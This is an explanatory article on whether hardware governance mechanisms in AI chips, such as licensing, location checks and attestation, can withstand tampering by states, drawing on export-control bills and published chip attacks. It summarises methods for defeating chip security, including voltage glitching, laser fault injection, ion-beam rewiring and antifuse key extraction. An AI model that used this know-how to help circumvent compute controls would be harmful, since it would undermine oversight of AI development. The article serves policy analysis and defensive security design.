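# Can governed AI chips resist tampering by a state?

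## What is a governed AI chip, and what does tampering with it mean?

A governed AI chip is a processor for artificial intelligence with a built-in mechanism that limits its use or reports on it to someone other than its owner, such as the manufacturer, a national regulator or a body that several states set up by treaty. Much of the interest in these chips comes from export controls. The United States restricts sales of the most capable AI chips to China, but smugglers still get some of them there. A chip that stopped working for unauthorized users would be less worth smuggling. Some researchers also see a use in arms control, where states that agreed to limit AI development could use such chips to check one another's compliance.

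US lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 and were still negotiating it as part of the annual defence bill in mid-November 2026. It would require a way to verify that nobody has diverted an exported AI chip. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 accepts software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including periodic on-site audits, according to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Bill Foster, a cosponsor, intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which cites reporting by MIT Technology Review. The chip industry's trade association called the Chip Security Act's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible",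 but Foster says that representatives of NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, privately told him the company could implement them. They disagree about whether chips can report their location at all. It is harder to establish whether anyone could still trust those reports after a government had used a laboratory to tamper with the chip.

### From die to rack

The word "chip" can mean any of several objects, one inside another. The innermost is the die, a rectangle of silicon that holds the transistors, with layers of metal wiring above them. Printing equipment limits the size of a single die, so designers now join several. Most AI accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs). One of these, NVIDIA's Rubin, has two dies of the maximum size and eight sites for high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked dies, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More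 Compute in 10 Years*. In accelerators of this kind, a slab of very fine wiring called the interposer connects the processor to the memory, and the whole assembly sits in a package small enough to hold in one hand.

NVIDIA counts 12 chips in one Rubin GPU. Two GPUs and one general-purpose processor make up a "superchip" with 30 chips. A full rack holds 1,296 chips, including those in its 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors, and water at 45°C cools the rack. A 100-megawatt data centre would hold about 40,000 GPUs.

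These layers matter because some are harder to reach than others. Features on a modern die measure nanometres, and altering one takes laboratory instruments, while the connections on a circuit board are large enough to alter with ordinary electronics tools. Some security functions also sit off the die. On one version of NVIDIA's older H100, a device called the CEC checks the GPU's firmware, the low-level code that runs a device's own controllers, before it lets the GPU start. Data centres also have innocent reasons to open their racks, since some accelerators in a cluster of thousands are always failing.

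### What the mechanisms do

Most proposals involve licensing, counting, location or attestation. A licensing mechanism stops the chip unless it holds a current permission. Intel already sells similar licences, which unlock extra functions on its processors. A counting mechanism measures how much computation a chip does, so that a regulator could tell whether someone had trained a model above a threshold (a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set one at 10^26 operations). A location mechanism uses a server at a known place, which sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server, however the owner has arranged the network. Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity, configuration or activity, and the other functions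 depend on it whenever someone has to trust a chip's report remotely. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) surveys all of these, together with limits on how many chips an owner may connect.

### One licensed chip

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a deliberately minimal licensing scheme that a manufacturer might deliver as a firmware update. Each licence is a small file that names one chip, has its own serial number, and grants an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. Petrie's sample licence grants 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at two billion cycles a second would use up in just under six days. The regulator signs the file with a private key, a secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm the signature but cannot produce a new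 one.

The chip then works through a short loop:

1. At power-on, secure boot confirms that the manufacturer signed the firmware. If not, the chip does not start.
2. The firmware looks for a licence and tests it. The licence must name this chip, its serial number must be higher than any the chip has used before, the allowance must be a sensible number, and the signature must match the regulator's public key.
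3. If the licence passes, the chip permanently records the serial number and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the clock ticks. At zero the chip halts and goes back to step 2.

An owner who wants unrestricted use of the chip can attack several parts of it. The regulator's public key need not be secret, but it must stay unaltered, because an owner who replaced it with their own could sign their own licences. The private keys for signing licences and firmware are never stored on the chip, and a thief who stole either one would not need to tamper with the chip in a laboratory. The check in step 2 must run correctly every time. The counter of used licences must never go backwards, which it could in ordinary flash memory, since an owner can copy the contents, use a licence and write the old contents back. Petrie suggests one-way fuses instead, though a chip may have only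 tens or hundreds to spare.

The clock has to measure work accurately, and someone who interfered with its signal wires might make it undercount. Petrie proposes taking several readings and comparing them. The last vulnerable part is the wiring between the check and the computation. The circuit that decides whether to halt the chip has to send a signal to the circuits that do the arithmetic. However good the cryptography is, an owner who can cut or override that signal can keep the chip running without forging anything.

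All of this depends on a root of trust, the small part of a chip whose keys and code all its other security checks rely on. In the licensed chip, it includes the code and public key used for secure boot, and a private key, unique to the device, used for attestation. The manufacturer keeps a list of the matching public keys. A regulator would want signed evidence that the chip runs current firmware and that the owner has been using up licences instead of hoarding them. An owner who extracts the device's private key can sign the same statements on an ordinary computer, whatever the real chip is doing.

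This layout leaves several routes of attack. The owner can open the package and read or rewire the circuit with tools such as a focused ion beam, which cuts and deposits material at very small scale. The owner can also work out secrets from side channels such as power use or radio emissions. In fault injection, the owner disturbs the chip at a chosen moment, for example by lowering the voltage during the check, so that it accepts something it should reject. The owner can replace the firmware with altered code that gets past the signature check, or with an old, genuinely signed version that has no licensing in it. A state with access to the supply chain can corrupt the chip during design or manufacture, or substitute a fake before delivery.

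### Resistance, evidence, response

Tamper resistance is how hard it is to alter a device or read its secrets. Tamper evidence means that interference leaves a trace an inspector can find later. Tamper response is an automatic reaction to detected interference, such as erasing keys or disabling the chip. These ideas predate microchips. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance* (2020) describes mechanical cipher machines that lost their key settings when someone opened the case, and "tattle-tale containers" that showed whether anyone had got at the paper keys inside.

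A device can have one of these properties without the others. A thick steel box with no seal or alarm provides only resistance. A paper seal offers almost no resistance, and its evidence is useful only if an inspector checks it and the owner cares about being caught. Response can be the most forceful of the three, but it needs working sensors and a source of energy, so an electronic alarm without power may provide no protection.

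"Tamper-proof" means little unless the attacker is named. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) use the word for a sealed enclosure containing an AI chip and a second processor that monitors the chip. They want the enclosure to withstand even highly motivated states, but concede that early versions may have to compromise on security. O'Gara and colleagues define a measure as tamper-proof if it makes tampering impossible within the capabilities and budget of any relevant attacker, and as tamper-resistant if it makes tampering too expensive for some relevant attackers but not all. The same enclosure could therefore be tamper-proof against a smuggling ring but only tamper-resistant against a national laboratory.

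The tools available to an attacker also change over time. In 1986 Anderson, then working in banking, asked a smartcard salesman why the cards were secure. The salesman answered that the machinery to make one cost $20 million. But an attacker did not need that machinery to break a card, and by the time of Anderson's chapter, anyone could rent a focused ion beam for about a hundred dollars an hour.

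### When the holder is the attacker

Most work on chip security has tried to protect the user's secrets from other people, but a governed chip has to withstand its own user. O'Gara and colleagues point out that today's trusted execution environments, the protected areas of a processor that keep code and data safe from the machine's operator, are not physically secure against an operator who is free to take the hardware apart. Such an operator has time and privacy, controls the power supply, temperature and network connection, and usually has some spare units to ruin while learning how to tamper with the chip.

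Bank cards and pay-television cards had to resist tampering by the people who held them long before anyone proposed governed AI chips. For years people put only modest effort into breaking smartcards because there was little to gain. As Anderson remarks, hacking your own phone's SIM card only lets you charge calls to your own account. Satellite television gave people a stronger motive. Broadcasters encrypted *Star Trek* in 1993, viewers in Germany had no legal way to buy it, and many engineering students looked for ways around the encryption.

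The attacks that they and other card hackers found apply rather well to Petrie's licensed chip. Some payphone cards took the voltage for writing to memory from an outside contact, so covering that contact with sticky tape stopped the counter from going down and gave the holder unlimited calls. In one pay-TV card, a separate cryptographic chip worked out the decryption key and passed it to a processor that decided whether to release it, and pirates tapped the wire between the two. Some early pay-TV systems switched on every channel and then broadcast messages to cancel the ones a customer had not paid for, and a small device between card and decoder blocked those messages. This last attack is a good argument for licences that expire. Petrie (2025) argues in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that an AI chip has to stop by default for the same reason, because nobody can reliably send an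 "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place.

The damage from breaking a card also depends on where the secrets are. Pay-TV cards often shared one universal key, so a single compromise let pirates make counterfeits in quantity. This is a class break, an attack that, once developed, works on every unit of a product with little extra effort. A thief who breaks a bank card gets into only one account. This is a per-chip attack, because the physical work starts again with each unit.

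Anderson judges that the best cryptographic modules in banking and government withstand all known types of physical attack, and fail only through insecure software or the insecure devices around them. But those modules do a narrow job, and an AI accelerator draws hundreds of watts that have to leave the box as heat. Card issuers could also replace a broken design fairly quickly and cheaply. Replacing a data centre full of accelerators would be much harder, particularly in a country that did not want to hand them back.

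### Ranking the attackers

Anderson's chapter describes a ranking of attackers that IBM published in 1991 when it launched a cryptographic module for banks. Class 1 attackers are "clever outsiders", who are often very intelligent but know too little about the system, have only moderately sophisticated equipment, and tend to exploit existing weaknesses. Class 2 attackers are "knowledgeable insiders", who have specialised training, potential access to most of the system, and often very good instruments. Class 3 attackers are "funded organisations", which can assemble teams with complementary skills, analyse a system in depth, and design new attacks with the most advanced tools. Their teams may include Class 2 attackers.

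IBM aimed that 1991 module at Class 2 and its successor, the 4758, at Class 3. Anderson and his students attacked the 4758 for about five years and never found a way through its hardware, but they found flaws in the banking software that most customers ran on it.

Anderson now calls the ranking "a bit dated", because clever outsiders rent Class 3 equipment and Class 3 now includes commercial competitors and even university teams. For governed chips, I think the ranking's weakness is mostly in its top class, Class 3.

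A university laboratory and a major state both belong in IBM's Class 3, but the state may also help design or manufacture the chips and may know of unpublished cryptographic weaknesses, as Petrie notes in the 2025 design. IBM's classes also leave out whether the attacker minds being caught and how many devices the attacker needs to break. A bank can lose a great deal through one compromised module, whereas a state needs thousands of working accelerators to train a large AI model, so Petrie aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more.

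## How secure would the mechanism have to be?

How secure a governed chip must be depends mainly on how many chips an attacker has to break and whether the attacker fears detection. A covert adversary cheats only if it expects to go undetected, while an overt adversary breaks the rules openly and only has to defeat the chip's protections. *Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the technical volume of a three-part study of sealed enclosures for AI chips, applies this distinction to four uses of the same hardware.

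| Use | Adversary | Chips it must break | Is later detection enough? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domestic oversight | A company, covert | As many as the hidden work needs | Usually |
| Treaty verification | A state, covert | As many as the hidden work needs | Yes, if other states can still react |
| Treaty enforcement | A state, covert or overt | Thousands or millions | Not against an overt state |
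| Protection of model weights | An outside thief or a rogue employee | Possibly one | Rarely |

In domestic oversight, the suspect is a company that develops AI under its own government's rules. Any employee might report tampering, so the company can involve only a few trusted people. Even so, dozens of Volkswagen employees worked on the modifications that let its cars cheat in emissions tests. If inspectors visited at random, the company would have to tamper in ways that are hard to see, or tamper with only a few chips that it could report as lost. Petrie and Aarne think such a company might look for a firmware flaw that would seem accidental. Detecting tampering afterward is usually enough, because a government can prosecute a company within its borders.

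A state that secretly cheats on a treaty is also a covert adversary, but a much more capable one. It could assign hundreds of specialists to the job, and its intelligence services already know how to keep secrets. It may have helped design the chip, and could have steered the design towards an enclosure that a particular laser attack defeats. Petrie and Aarne doubt that anyone could confidently rule out flaws of this kind. They still consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for verification, as long as nobody could tamper with many devices unnoticed.

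The evidence also has to appear while other states can still respond. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 chips in 56 days. A state that tampered with its chips just after an annual inspection could finish several training runs of that length before the next inspection.

In treaty enforcement, other states rely on the chips to block forbidden work as well as to reveal it. The state that owns the chips may cheat quietly, or renounce the treaty and stop caring about secrecy. It could then assign thousands of experts to find flaws and set up a production line for disabling the controls. Seals that only reveal tampering would not deter it. For this use, Petrie and Aarne want an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator before an intruder can bypass the rules or extract the keys.

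When the mechanism is meant to protect model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the chip's owner wants it to work and can add guards and locked doors to the chip's own protection. But a thief may need to break only one device, and nobody can recall the weights once a copy exists.

### One chip or thousands

Suppose a laboratory needs a week to open a chip and defeat its controls. It might steal a valuable set of weights in that time, but it would need about 190 years to free 10,000 chips from their licences. A state with 200 such laboratories could free them in about a year. A thief can also ruin the chip while stealing the weights, but an owner escaping a licence needs the chip to keep working afterwards.

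This arithmetic applies only to a per-chip attack, because the number of chips hardly matters in a class break. In Petrie's licensed chip, cutting the connection between the licence check and the arithmetic circuits would be a per-chip attack. Stealing the regulator's signing key would be a class break, as would finding a bug in the firmware that reads the licences or a mistake in the rules that lets a forbidden training run pass as permitted work.

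A physical attack on a few chips can lead to an attack that works on many. A state might spend months taking a few chips apart and discover a secret that all of them share, or a flaw that it can exploit with software alone. Breaking the first chip would then take far more time and money than breaking the rest. Giving each chip its own keys removes the shared secret, but every chip with the same firmware still has the same bugs.

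A licensing scheme can therefore survive the loss of one chip, or even a few hundred, as long as the next one is still hard to break. This requirement is less demanding than preventing a state from ever breaking a chip, but it is harder to test, because breaking one chip in an experiment does not show how much it would cost an attacker to break the ten-thousandth.

### Is evidence enough against a state?

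*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts attackers into three tiers and, unlike IBM's older ranking, gives states their own tier.

Tier 1 consists of commercial actors who want to avoid licensing costs or reporting rules. They would mostly alter firmware, disguise their workloads or exploit errors in the licence check. Ansari thinks signed firmware and properly enforced secure boot can stop them in principle.

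Tier 2 consists of well-resourced non-state groups that operate from a country that tolerates them. They could buy equipment to measure a chip's power use or radio emissions, or to disturb its voltage, and would use it on selected chips.

Tier 3 consists of states with failure-analysis laboratories, which are equipped to take a chip apart and examine or alter its circuits. These states could rewire a chip with a focused ion beam or reverse-engineer the whole design. Ansari considers it economically implausible that even a state would do this to thousands of chips, and worries more about a state inserting a backdoor during design or manufacture, because it would affect an entire production run. That judgment depends on the cost per chip. If each chip took only a week, a state might well pay for 200 laboratories.

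Ansari concludes from these tiers that the hardware should make circumvention more expensive than compliance for the first two. Against states, it should ensure that tampering leaves traces, which inspectors could find by examining chips, cutting samples open or checking them against a registry. Ansari's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA works with the consent of the states it inspects and cannot switch off their reactors. Tamper evidence has a similar political advantage, since many governments would object if a foreign power could disable their computers.

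This seems right as a standard for verification, but it requires a treaty that lets someone inspect the chips. Petrie and Aarne also argue that a system need only make cheating not worthwhile for most actors. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent, claiming that impromptu inspections made secret violations harder. The example is a poor one because the convention has never had a standing inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for roughly two decades after signing it.

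The standard fails against an overt adversary, as the IAEA's own history shows. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month, and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Other governments had ample warning but did not stop it. A state with a large stock of governed chips could likewise announce that it was leaving an AI treaty and start breaking the chips' security the same day.

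The prospect of punishment might still deter a state from tampering. Other states could withhold new licences, but that would matter only until the tampering state defeated the licensing. They could also refuse to sell it more chips, but the chips it already had would lose their value slowly. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that a generation of accelerators remains useful for the most advanced AI development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next generation launches. A government that expected to gain a decisive lead in that time might accept the punishment.

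Enforcement against a state that tampers openly therefore needs a tamper response, and enough resistance to give the response time to work. Anything the state can still break must take long enough to break that other countries have time to react.

### What current rules and standards require

The US Chip Security Act mainly targets smuggling, and neither of two published versions sets a minimum level of tamper resistance. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it, would require exported AI chips to have location verification within 180 days of enactment. Licensed exporters would have to report credible information that someone had tampered with a chip or tried to, for instance by faking its location. The Commerce Department would also have to study methods of preventing tampering and estimate the cost of defeating those methods "at scale", which is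 the figure that matters most for licensing.

Bill Huizenga, who sponsors the Act in the House, offered a softer version in June 2026 as an addition to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) keeps the cost estimate but gives the department a year to impose the first requirements. It makes the duty to report tampering optional, saying only that the final rule "may include" it. Within two years, and annually for three years after that, the department would assess whether the mechanisms needed strengthening, and could then require better ones. The amendment does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a geofence that would disable a chip outside an approved area, or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware.

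These provisions make sense against a smuggler, who is a covert adversary. If a chip stops responding or auditors cannot find it, investigators have a reason to look into the buyer. The provisions would accomplish little once the chip had reached a state laboratory, because the United States might know it was missing but could not turn it off.

The Act is now close to passing. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach it and two other chip bills to the defence bill. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval the measures needed, and that Congress might release the full package within days. In the same week, NVIDIA announced that it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to adopt software that can track processors for government audits.

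The government does not seem to be planning for many inspectors. *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate for the version of the bill that a House committee approved in March, allows for the equivalent of ten more employees and $12 million through 2031. The employees would write regulations, process export licences, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports.

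*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI companies, is far more demanding. It describes defences that could plausibly stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The assumed attacker is equivalent to 1,000 people who have expertise years ahead of public knowledge and work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the top level in a 2024 RAND report on protecting model weights.

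One broken chip could expose the weights, so the draft requires tamper protection wherever an accelerator holds confidential data unencrypted, including the memory, the arithmetic cores and the root of trust. The accelerator must keep its keys in a separate secure element that the host computer cannot read, block the host from protected memory, encrypt its links to other accelerators, and run only signed code. Chipmakers must take precautions during design and manufacture, because a backdoor installed then could bypass all other protections. The draft also calls for physical inspection of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests.

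The draft does not specify how long a chip must hold out against a laboratory. It leaves the choice of tamper protection to a risk assessment and lists erasing sensitive data as an optional response to tampering. Current chips still fall short. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depend on a trusted execution environment in a separate general-purpose processor to isolate memory and verify code, and that commercial vendors exclude physical attacks from the threats they defend against. The researchers want AI companies to be able to reach Security Level 5 by 2028 or 2029, but do not know whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

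Much of the protection in the standard also comes from the building around the chips. Only people with the highest clearance may enter the secure area unescorted, and even they may not work there alone. A hardware limit on outgoing data is supposed to make sending the weights out impractical even if every other defence fails. A state that owned governed chips would control the building and employ the guards, so the chips would have to resist tampering without these protections.

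## What can a state laboratory do by opening the chip?

A state that owns governed chips can take some to a failure-analysis laboratory. Chipmakers run these laboratories to find out why chips fail, so a country with chip factories already has the instruments and people who use them every day.

Only some of these methods leave the chip working. An owner who wants to get around a licence needs one of those methods, but an owner who only wants a key can destroy the chip that holds it.

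### From the package to the wires

An attacker first removes the package. Acid dissolves the plastic around a simple chip, and Anderson's *Tamper Resistance* explains that the techniques are well known. A large accelerator is harder to unpackage because its dies sit face down on thousands of tiny connections, which must survive if the chip is to work again. But the back of each die faces the cooler, so removing the cooling hardware gets the attacker close to bare silicon.

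To recover the design, engineers strip the chip layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope, and use software to turn the pictures into a circuit diagram. This destroys the chip. Anyone can rent the equipment and buy the software, and Anderson thinks skilled reverse engineers are now the scarce resource. Some companies do this work commercially. In 2023 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei phone and found that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, had made the phone's processor on a 7-nanometre (nm) process.

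Larger circuits are harder to reconstruct. *Hardware Security Evaluation of MAX 10 FPGA* (2019) covers a 55 nm field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose owner can reconfigure its logic after manufacture. The evaluators removed the silicon from the back and exposed the circuit that controls debugging. They expected even this circuit, with about 60,000 gates, to be quite hard to reverse-engineer. An NVIDIA Blackwell GPU has 208 billion transistors, but an attacker needs to understand only the licence check and the root of trust. The resulting circuit diagram applies to every chip of the same design, and a state that helped design the chip may already have it.

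In microprobing, an engineer places a fine needle on a wire and records the signal while the chip runs. Attackers usually add an ion beam to get past the limits of needles alone, according to *Defense-in-Depth* (2019). If a chip does not mask its computations, an attacker can reconstruct the key from a recording of a single line of the processor's bus, the shared wires that carry its data. Needles can also interfere with a chip. Some pay-TV pirates grounded a control line so that the card's processor could no longer jump to other parts of its program. It stepped through its whole memory instead, and the pirates copied the contents off the bus.

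A focused ion beam can cut a wire or, with a suitable gas, deposit new metal or insulation. Anderson puts its useful resolution at under 10 nanometres for cutting and a few tens of nanometres for depositing. Chipmakers use it to test a correction on a prototype before they pay for a new version. It is the most direct tool for disconnecting a licence check from the arithmetic circuits, although a mistake can ruin the chip.

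### Reading through the back

Silicon is fairly transparent to near-infrared light, so a near-infrared laser aimed at the back of a die reaches the transistors. Its reflection changes slightly with the voltage on each one. Engineers use this to watch signals inside a chip without touching a wire, and an attacker can use it to read a key while the chip runs.

An attacker has to stop the chip's clock to take a still image of its circuits. Secure chips often have sensors that detect a stopped clock or an abnormal voltage and erase the keys. In *Chypnosis*, Mitard, Monfared and colleagues (2025) got past such sensors on AMD's 28 nm FPGAs by very quickly lowering the supply voltage to a little over half its normal level. At that voltage the transistors stop switching, but the registers, which are small memory elements inside the logic, still hold their data. The team then varied the supply voltage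 slightly while scanning the chip with a commercial failure-analysis microscope. Only the transistors that were switched on showed up in the image, so the team could read the stored bits from a single snapshot.

One clock sensor detected that the clock had stopped, but the circuit that should have overwritten the secret no longer had enough voltage to do so. The voltage alarm failed because it relied on a converter that took time to produce each reading, and a fast enough voltage drop put the chip to sleep before the next one. Mitard and colleagues discuss countermeasures but say that many need changes outside the chip or do not suit existing hardware.

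Other laser methods work on a chip that is switched off. In 2018 Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues gently heated the key memory of a 20 nm FPGA with a laser, measured the tiny changes in current, and recovered a 256-bit key. A battery powered the memory to preserve the key, but the rest of the chip was off and could not react. They used a type of professional microscope that can cost $500,000 or more. *Evaluation of Low-Cost Thermal Laser Stimulation for Data Extraction and Key Readout* (2020) repeated the attack with about $100,000 of equipment.

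Storing a key in permanent memory only partly protects it from laser attacks. The method in *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) locates a key by loading different keys into a practice chip, so it cannot directly extract a key that nobody can change. But such a key is often used only to decrypt other keys, which end up in registers where an attacker can find them with the laser. A governed chip has a similar problem because it must read its attestation key out of storage to sign a report.

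### The RP2350 challenge

The best public test of several of these methods involved a cheap microcontroller, the RP2350. Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small computers, launched it in August 2024 with secure boot, sensors to detect voltage glitches, and antifuse memory for keys. The company stored a 128-bit secret in the antifuses, locked the chip so that only signed code could run, and offered $10,000 to the first person to retrieve the secret within a month. Nobody did, so it extended the deadline to the end of the year and doubled the prize. In January 2025 it announced four valid entries. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* describes them, along with a fifth attack by Hextree, a security firm the company had hired to evaluate the chip.

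Aedan Cullen attacked the power supply to the chip's antifuse memory. At start-up, the chip reads its security settings from this memory, along with a known "guard" value used to detect power faults. When Cullen cut the power at the right moment, the memory kept returning the guard value instead of the settings. That value happened to switch the chip to a second set of processor cores with debugging enabled, which made the secret easy to read.

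Marius Muench disturbed the main supply voltage so that the processor skipped an instruction during a reboot and ran unsigned code. The glitch sensors did not prevent this because they were tuned for a 150 MHz clock, and this part of the start-up code used a slower one. Muench, Cullen and colleagues explained this in *Security through Transparency*, presented at a conference in August 2025. The work took Muench several months, with many dead ends.

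Kévin Courdesses ground away part of the package and fired a laser pulse at the back of the die just before the signature check. The chip then checked properly signed firmware but ran Courdesses's code. The laser did not set off the voltage sensors. Courdesses built the equipment on a limited budget, and home-made laser systems now cost less than €1,000, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). Hextree used electromagnetic pulses from a small coil, which also produce faults too localized for the sensors to detect. Two well-timed pulses stopped the chip from locking part of its memory.

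The fourth prize went to a team at the security company IOActive, which read the antifuses directly.

### How IOActive read the antifuses

Each cell in the RP2350's antifuse memory has a very thin insulating layer. To store a 1, a high voltage punches a hole through the layer, which makes a connection instead of breaking one as an ordinary fuse does. The hole is too small to see with a scanning electron microscope. Synopsys, which designed the memory, advertised that its contents were "virtually impossible to detect using physical attack". The known alternative was to cut out a thin slice around each bit and image it with a transmission electron microscope, which took about a day and cost several thousand dollars per bit. Reading a 256-bit key this way would have cost more than half a million dollars.

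*Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to see many bits at once. The team removed the package, polished the chip down to the contacts just above the transistors, and scanned it with a weak ion beam, which deposits positive charge. In a programmed cell the charge leaks away through the punctured layer and the contact looks bright, while in a blank cell it builds up and the contact looks dark. The team read a block of 4,096 bits in about an hour, not counting preparation. They needed two practice chips and about three days to work out which contact held which bit.

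A skilled attacker starting from nothing would need one to two weeks on practice chips and then one to two days for each target, according to IOActive's white paper, *RP2350 Hacking Challenge* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025). The instrument costs several hundred thousand dollars, but a university laboratory will rent one out for about $200 an hour.

Two cells share each contact, so a bright spot shows only that at least one of them holds a 1. This still reveals the whole key if the neighbouring cells are blank, as they often would be. Raspberry Pi says that IOActive has "(almost)" demonstrated the extraction. In August 2025, Zonenberg and colleagues at IOActive reported that they expected to separate the pairs by grounding half of the wires, but their first experiment had failed and they had not had time for another. Preparing the chip can also destroy the data. In one early test,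 a different polishing method turned every antifuse in the array into a 1.

By then Raspberry Pi had revised the chip to fix the other four attacks. The presentation by Muench and colleagues lists no fix for this one. Users can store the opposite of each bit in the neighbouring cell so that every contact looks bright, but an attacker who learned to separate the pairs would defeat this. A better repair is to encrypt the stored data with logic elsewhere on the chip, so that an attacker has to find the encryption circuit among millions of gates and reconstruct it. But if every chip has the same circuit, the attacker only has to do this once.

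Several designs for governed chips rely on antifuses. Petrie's off-switch uses antifuse memory that the manufacturer programs in a trusted facility. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests scattering thousands or millions of antifuses through an accelerator, so that an alarm could blow them and leave the chip permanently useless. IOActive's attack reads antifuses but does not restore blown ones, so it does not defeat either use by itself. It also does not matter if a state reads the regulator's public key.

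The attack matters where security depends on keeping the contents secret. It destroys the chip. If each chip has its own attestation key, the state loses an accelerator and gains the ability to impersonate it, which isn't worthwhile unless the state has an unregistered chip to put in its place. A key shared by thousands of chips would be much more valuable, so Zonenberg and colleagues recommend keys unique to each device. They also advise designers not to assume that any memory on a chip is unreadable.

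### Shields and sensors on the die

Smartcard makers have tried to stop this kind of work since 1995, when the chipmaker STM added a mesh to a card. A thin sensor wire zigzagged across the top metal layer, and if the chip found a break or a short circuit at power-up, it overwrote its keys. Anderson says that such meshes can greatly increase the cost of an attack, particularly if several sensor lines carry real signals, because an attacker who cuts a line has to repair it. But an operator with an ion beam can easily get through a mesh that has no power. The operator can bring a hidden signal up through a small insulated hole, or work out where to cut so that a whole section stops working. Hard coatings such as silicon carbide slow the operator down.

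A mesh on the front of a chip does not protect the back. In *Black-box Laser Fault Injection on a Secure Memory*, Hériveaux fired a laser through the back of a memory chip and got it to release the secret of a bitcoin wallet. The chip had a top-metal shield, voltage sensors and its own clock, but no protection against lasers. Shields also fail against IOActive's method, because the attacker polishes them away and never switches the chip on.

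The RP2350's sensors caught many voltage glitches, but Hextree found that they missed enough to make attacks feasible with some effort. Raspberry Pi has since lowered its estimates of how well the sensors work and how much a laser attack costs. The chip has done better against attacks that measure its power use. In July 2025 the company challenged people to recover a key this way from its hardened encryption code, and after almost six months no one had won, according to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*.

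On-die protection can therefore make an attack slower and riskier, which matters most when a state has to repeat it on thousands of chips. But each sensor detects a particular kind of disturbance, and the published attacks mostly succeeded by causing a different kind or by attacking when the chip could not respond. A state can also practice on spare chips until it knows what triggers the sensors.

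### Is a leading AI chip harder to break?

The chips in these experiments were made on processes between 55 nm and 20 nm, while leading accelerators use processes labelled 5 nm or below. Petrie's off-switch paper cites a study of the limits of ion beams at 14 nm. The finest wires on a 5 nm chip are roughly 15 nm wide, with gaps about as narrow. An ion beam might cut one of these wires without hitting its neighbours, but at the precision Anderson gives, it could not lay down a replacement that small. Wires in the upper layers are much thicker, so the difficulty depends on which layers carry the critical signals.

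Lasers have a similar problem. Mitard and colleagues used light with a wavelength of 1.3 micrometres, and their sharpest lens could focus it to a spot about 0.9 micrometres wide. In the 5 nm process of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes NVIDIA's GPUs, a memory cell takes up 0.021 square micrometres, so the spot would cover about 27 cells. Lenses that press against the silicon can narrow the spot to around 0.2 micrometres, which would cover one or two cells. Registers are larger than memory cells and would be easier to tell apart. An attack on a 5 nm chip therefore looks difficult but not physically impossible.

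Large accelerator dies are also much harder to polish evenly. The RP2350's die measures 5.5 square millimetres and has eight metal layers, while the largest accelerator dies have about 150 times that area and often 15 or more layers. An attacker who wants the chip to keep working must also avoid damaging the memory stacks beside the die or the interposer underneath. A laboratory can limit the heat by studying the licence check while the arithmetic circuits are idle.

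Other features help the attacker. Current accelerators have their memory beside the processor rather than on top of it, which leaves the back of the processor within reach of a laser. This may change, because Intel's newest process puts power wiring on the back of the die, which would block much of the view, and stacked chips could have shielding built through several layers, according to Knechtel, Sinanoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs*. The state also has plenty of chips to practise on. Some security functions may be on parts that are easier to attack. A separate controller, like the one that checks firmware on some H100s, does not need an advanced process, and its features may be no smaller than those of chips that researchers have already broken.

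Antifuses have moved to advanced processes, and *A 16Kb Antifuse One-Time-Programmable Memory* describes TSMC's first 5 nm version. IOActive (2025) considers it highly likely that every product with the same Synopsys memory family on TSMC's 40 nm process is vulnerable. The team expects the physics to apply to antifuses much more widely, but had not tested other designs or processes when it announced the result.

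No public work appears to show anyone opening a current AI accelerator and extracting its root keys or permanently disabling its controls. Researchers have physically attacked systems that run language models, but Knechtel and colleagues found that most if not all of these attacks involved ordinary processors.

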